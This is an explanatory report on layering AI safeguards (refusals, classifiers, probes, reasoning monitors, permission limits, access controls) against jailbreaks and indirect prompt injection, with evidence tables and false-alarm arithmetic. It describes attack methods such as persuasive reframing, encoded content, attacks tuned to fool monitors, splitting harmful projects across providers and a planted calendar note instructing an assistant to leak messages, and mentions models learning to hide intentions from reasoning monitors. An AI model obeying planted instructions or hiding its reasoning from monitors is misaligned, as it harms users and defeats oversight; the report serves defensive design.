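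The correlation between layers' failures is hard to measure in good systems because they rarely fail. Red teamers found only one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's final system, which is too few to calculate a correlation. When two layers each miss 1% of attacks, a test with 1,000 attacks would produce an average of about 0.1 joint misses if the errors were unrelated and 1.1 if their correlation (φ) were 0.1. With 10,000 attacks the averages would be 1 and 11, which testers could usually tell apart. Testers could also loosen each layer's threshold until it missed perhaps 10% of attacks, measure φ, and repeat the test at stricter settings to see whether φ changes. For the strongest systems, they may have to compare how many hours attackers need with and without each layer, since time can be measured even when only a few attacks succeed.

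## Which layer should handle which threat

Operators have to arrange their defenses before anyone has measured how often the layers fail together. One workable rule is to assign each threat to a layer that has the information to recognize it and back that layer with another that fails for a different reason. The table applies this rule to six threats. "First layer" means the layer an operator relies on most, even if another runs earlier.

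| Threat | First layer | Backup | Likely failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful request | Generator's refusals | Input classifier | Retraining weakens the refusals | Good for both layers |
| Persuasive reframing | Exchange classifier | Generator trained to work out intent | The same answer serves good and bad purposes | Mixed |
| Disguised or scattered content | Exchange classifier | Probe, or a monitor on the generator's reasoning | A disguise the classifier can't decode | Good for the classifier, thin for the backup |
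| Text aimed at the classifier | A second monitor of a different kind | Generator's refusals | An attack tuned to both monitors | Small tests; the backup is inference |
| Harmful project split into innocent queries | Monitoring of the user's history | Limits on who gets the strongest model | Several accounts or providers | Mostly inference |
| Instructions planted in material an agent reads | Permission limits and fixed rules on actions | Check on incoming text, and a generator trained to ignore such instructions | Harm through permitted actions | Good for fixed attacks, thin for adaptive ones |

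The order within each row is an inference, because most studies tested either one layer at a time or a whole stack at once.

### Requests that state or hide their purpose

An openly harmful request contains all the information the generator or an input classifier needs to recognize it. The generator is the first choice for handling it because it has to read the request anyway, and current generators are good at refusing plain requests. Timm and colleagues found that every model they tested refused almost all of their chemical and explosives requests when no jailbreak was used. Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked almost none of these requests before generation, so the generator or a later monitor must have refused them.

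Retraining can weaken this ability, and SecureBio's tests of an early GPT-6.2 Astra showed that a new model can lack it. A separate classifier is a good backup because changes to the generator don't affect it. A probe would probably be a riskier backup, since retraining also changes the activations it reads.

In persuasive reframing, the attacker adds a story or a claimed profession, or rewords the request until its purpose is hard to see. This works best when the harm depends on the user's stated intent. For example, a question about getting a gun for a crime becomes an ordinary one once the user leaves out the crime. Timm and colleagues avoided this in half of their 360 test requests by asking for technical content that is harmful in itself. However the attacker frames such a request, the answer has to contain the harmful content for the attack to succeed, so an exchange classifier can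 look for it there.

Studies disagree about how well classifiers stop rewriting attacks. Exchange classifiers stopped nearly all of one such attack in Luo and Han's tests, but Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model barely reduced a similar one. Yeo and colleagues got better results from a generator trained to state the user's intent than from general-purpose classifiers. An operator that has only a general-purpose classifier could therefore reasonably rely mainly on the generator instead.

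Sometimes neither layer has enough information to tell a legitimate researcher from an attacker, because both could send the same request and need the same answer. The operator then has to know who is asking. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug whose developers isolated toxic components of snake venom. Similarly, the makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against.

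### Content that someone has to decode

An exchange classifier can usually find the pieces of a scattered request, or the key to a code, in the conversation. Red-teaming by Cunningham and colleagues gives some support for relying on such a classifier, backed by a probe as in their final system.

An operator can use the generator's own decoding to catch disguises that the classifier can't decode. Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring the generator's reasoning and activations, alongside independent filters on input and output.

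Many generators write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor that reasoning even if users never see it. Timm and colleagues expect signs of harmful compliance to appear there first, especially when the final answer is encoded or translated. Developers also don't need to train a generator to follow users' style instructions in its private reasoning, so attackers may find that reasoning harder to disguise. Consistent with this, Zhu and colleagues' agent tended to work in plain text even when its task arrived in cipher. However, training a model against such a monitor can teach it to hide its intentions, a danger discussed in sources that Timm and colleagues cite.

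Timm and colleagues think probes are often harder to get past than text filters because they depend on how the generator processes the answer. They add that developers must calibrate and validate probes. Probes also need testing under attack, as the failure of Alotaibi and Ahmed's midway probe shows.

The recommended input and output filters would recognize common encodings, structured data and text extracted from images, and would take the conversation's history into account. Timm and colleagues advise against using these filters alone, since disguised or indirectly phrased content often gets past them.

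The recommendations are informed judgments based on defenses that developers have described publicly and on FAR.AI's experience attacking commercial models, not on experiments that added or removed each layer. Timm and colleagues also urge developers to test combinations of attack techniques, because a combination often works better than any one technique alone.

### Text aimed at the classifier

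To handle a monitor-side attack, the operator needs a second monitor that the attacker hasn't learned to fool, because giving a classifier more information doesn't protect it from this kind of attack. The two monitors should be of different kinds, because Leong found that an attacker with full access to two closely related classifiers could often get past both.

The generator is a plausible backup because this sort of attack often leaves the harmful request readable. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the generator was almost as accurate under one such attack as without it, so it must have understood the questions. The tests didn't measure whether it would refuse a harmful question, which depends on its training.

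A developer also has to decide how urgently to fix a bypass. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The current proposal scores a jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. The bypass that led to export controls on Fable 5 in June 2026 would score low on the first measure. It produced one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

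### A project in innocent pieces

When a user splits a harmful project into queries that are harmless on their own, the evidence is in the user's history. Pramod and colleagues showed that reading the whole conversation helps a monitor catch split-up tasks. Reading across separate conversations may help in the same way, but this is an inference, and it requires the operator to keep records.

According to the product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic by default keeps data from Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring. Some business customers have an agreement under which Anthropic retains nothing. Anthropic plans to run automated monitoring on exchanges stored in those customers' own systems. Until that is available, eligible customers can continue without it, and Anthropic presumably has little of their history to search. Even with the 30-day default, an attacker who spreads a project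 over several months may leave only part of it in the records at any time.

Timm and colleagues warn that an attacker blocked by one company's safeguards can try another company's model. The attacker could also split a project between companies so that neither sees the whole. Restricting the strongest models to approved users is a reasonable backup because it makes each piece less useful, though no study covered here has measured how much it helps.

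### Planted instructions and limits on permissions

An attacker can plant instructions in the email, files and web pages that an AI agent reads while it works, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. Suppose Maya suspects her colleagues are planning something and adds a note to a shared calendar telling the office's AI assistant to send her their messages. When the assistant opens the calendar to find a free evening, it reads the note and may follow it.

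No layer can reliably recognize injected instructions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to SQL injection, in which attackers enter database commands where a program expects ordinary text. Programmers prevent that by fixing the command's structure before inserting the user's text, so the database can't run the text as a command. Ordinary language has no equivalent structure, and a generator receives its instructions and the text it has to process as one stream of words.

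Detection has done badly against attackers who adapt. Narisetty and colleagues cite work by Nasr and colleagues on twelve published defenses, most of which were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks. Attacks tailored to the defenses succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Even a well-trained generator can fail if the attacker keeps trying. In coding tasks, injections against Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the success rate would be about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred, so some test cases must have been much harder to attack than others.

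An attack's success also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed on all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Against a persistent attacker, the safeguards therefore reduced the success rate by only about a quarter.

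Permission limits can contain the harm even if the attack goes undetected. The generator only proposes an action, and ordinary software outside it checks the proposal against a policy before carrying it out. Maya's colleagues could set a policy that the assistant may never send her anything from the planning thread. The note might cause the generator to propose such a message, and a monitor might classify the message as harmless, but the software would still block it because it applies the policy without interpreting the note.

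Security engineers have called this kind of check a reference monitor since the 1970s. It must examine every action, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify. A stricter design from the same period, Biba's integrity model, also restricts a program based on what it has read. Under its rules, the assistant could not take sensitive actions after opening the shared calendar unless a trusted person approved them.

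A policy can list what is forbidden or what is allowed. The rule layer that Yang tested checked for dangerous patterns and did badly on subjects its rules weren't written for. A list of allowed actions blocks everything else by default, including harmless actions its author didn't think of.

Some permission systems have performed very well on AgentDojo, a standard test of injection attacks. Progent, which checks each action against a list of privileges, reportedly cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%. CaMeL, which also tracks where data came from, allowed no successful attacks of the kind it was designed to stop. It completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens.

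The attacks in that benchmark predate the defenses, so Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that makes security tools for agents, tested Progent against an attack written to get past it. Their agent was a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows averages over three runs, with task completion measured under the standard attack.

| Application | Attack success: no defense | Progent | Progent, tailored attack | Tasks completed: no defense | Progent |
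|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Team chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office tools | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The tailored attack targeted the only part of Progent that isn't a fixed rule, the language model that writes the policy and can loosen it after reading the results of earlier actions. The attack presented the harmful action as routine and already approved. On average, it succeeded less often than the standard attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the softer wording also made the agent less likely to obey, so the low success rate may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defense. They didn't try an automatically optimized attack or one that used only permitted actions.

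Progent also made the agent less useful. No attack had succeeded with the office tools even without Progent, but adding it halved the number of completed tasks there. The defended agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. A stronger model might write better policies, but this test can't show whether it would.

Some harms remain even if a permission system works perfectly. If the assistant is allowed to post to a channel that Maya reads, a planted instruction could get it to reveal the party there without breaking any rule. It could also make the assistant write a misleading summary, which harms anyone who relies on it even though the assistant took no forbidden action.

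Some tasks also require an agent to act on untrusted text, such as creating a calendar event for a meeting proposed in an email. The usual solution is to ask the user to approve the action, but people who must approve many actions may stop checking them carefully.

A check on incoming text is a useful backup because it can act before the generator reads planted instructions. *LivePI* (2026) describes a defense that looks for suspicious patterns in the prompt at that point, then applies fixed rules before each action. The rules also take into account what the first check found and whether the session contains untrusted material.

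*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) compared several types of detector and found that none was best in every setting. It also cites research in which detectors flagged harmless text because it contained words such as "ignore" or "system".

The generator can also help. Timm and colleagues recommend training it to prioritize the developer's instructions over the user's, and the same principle can apply to text from files and websites. This training is only a backup. Narisetty and colleagues cite success rates of 68% and 75% for existing injection attacks on GPT-4o mini, an older model trained to rank instructions this way.

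### Deciding who gets access

Access controls use information about the user that a classifier can't reliably get from the conversation, where anyone can claim to be a vaccine researcher. Anthropic relies on them to offer the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards, and as Mythos 5.2. Organizations doing defensive security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes as available to "vetted organizations" through verification programs.

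Access can be granted in degrees. Anthropic also lets security teams apply for advanced cybersecurity capabilities on Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, so an organization that doesn't need the strongest model can get suitable safeguards on a weaker one. This limits the damage if the approval was a mistake.

A separate route for professionals lets the operator be stricter with everyone else. In August 2026, Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged that this made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research, and said it was working on giving researchers trusted access. Safeguards may interfere much less with other work. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of agents doing scientific research, compared with 75.3% for Mythos 5.2.

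Access controls fail for different reasons than classifiers do. An operator might approve the wrong organization, an employee of an approved organization might misuse the model, or an attacker might steal a login. In each case, the person misusing the model faces fewer monitors, so approved users still need a generator that refuses the worst requests and an operator that reviews their activity. This division of work is inferred from how the controls work, because Anthropic's figures measure what its classifiers block, not how often its vetting fails.

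### How much a flag tells an operator

Even a very accurate monitor mostly raises false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are attacks. Its monitor catches 95 of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.05% of the other exchanges:

false alarms = 0.0005 × 9,999,900 ≈ 5,000

share of flags that are real = 95 / (95 + 5,000) ≈ 1.9%

Catching all 100 attacks would raise that share only to about 2.0%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.005% would raise it to about 16%. Akinrele and Gowda similarly argue that developers should judge detectors at strict limits on false alarms, because most real traffic is harmless prompts.

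The monitor could still block every flagged exchange automatically, since it would wrongly block only one harmless exchange in 2,000. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on what a block does. Getting an answer from a weaker model instead is a minor inconvenience, but stopping an agent halfway through a long task could waste hours of a user's work. Suspending an account after a single flag would be a mistake about 98% of the time.

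Escalation makes better use of a weak signal. Suppose a second monitor rechecks the 5,095 flagged exchanges, confirms 90% of the attacks and clears 98% of the false alarms. About 86 attacks and 100 harmless exchanges stay flagged, so nearly half of the remaining flags are correct. However, the second monitor also clears nine or ten attacks that the first one caught. To avoid losing those, an operator could send every exchange the first monitor flags to a weaker model and use the second verdict only to decide on stronger measures.

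The second monitor may do worse than its ordinary test results suggest, because the harmless exchanges it receives are ones the first monitor has already misclassified. If it cleared only 80% of these false alarms, 1,000 would remain and about 8% of the remaining flags would be real.

Human review takes a lot of time at this scale. At five minutes per flag, checking all 5,095 would take about 425 hours, while checking only those that the better second monitor confirmed would take about 15. A reviewer who sees more than 50 false alarms for every real attack may also start to dismiss flags too quickly. Chat users won't wait for a person to approve an answer, so human review is better suited to irreversible actions by agents and to investigating accounts afterward.

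The number of flags is also a poor measure of whether the monitor still works. If attackers adapted and the monitor caught only 20 of the 100 attacks instead of 95, total flags would fall from about 5,095 to 5,020. Even if false alarms were independent, their number would typically vary by about 70 between batches of 10 million exchanges, so the operator could easily miss the change. To notice it, the operator would have to keep testing the monitor with new attacks.
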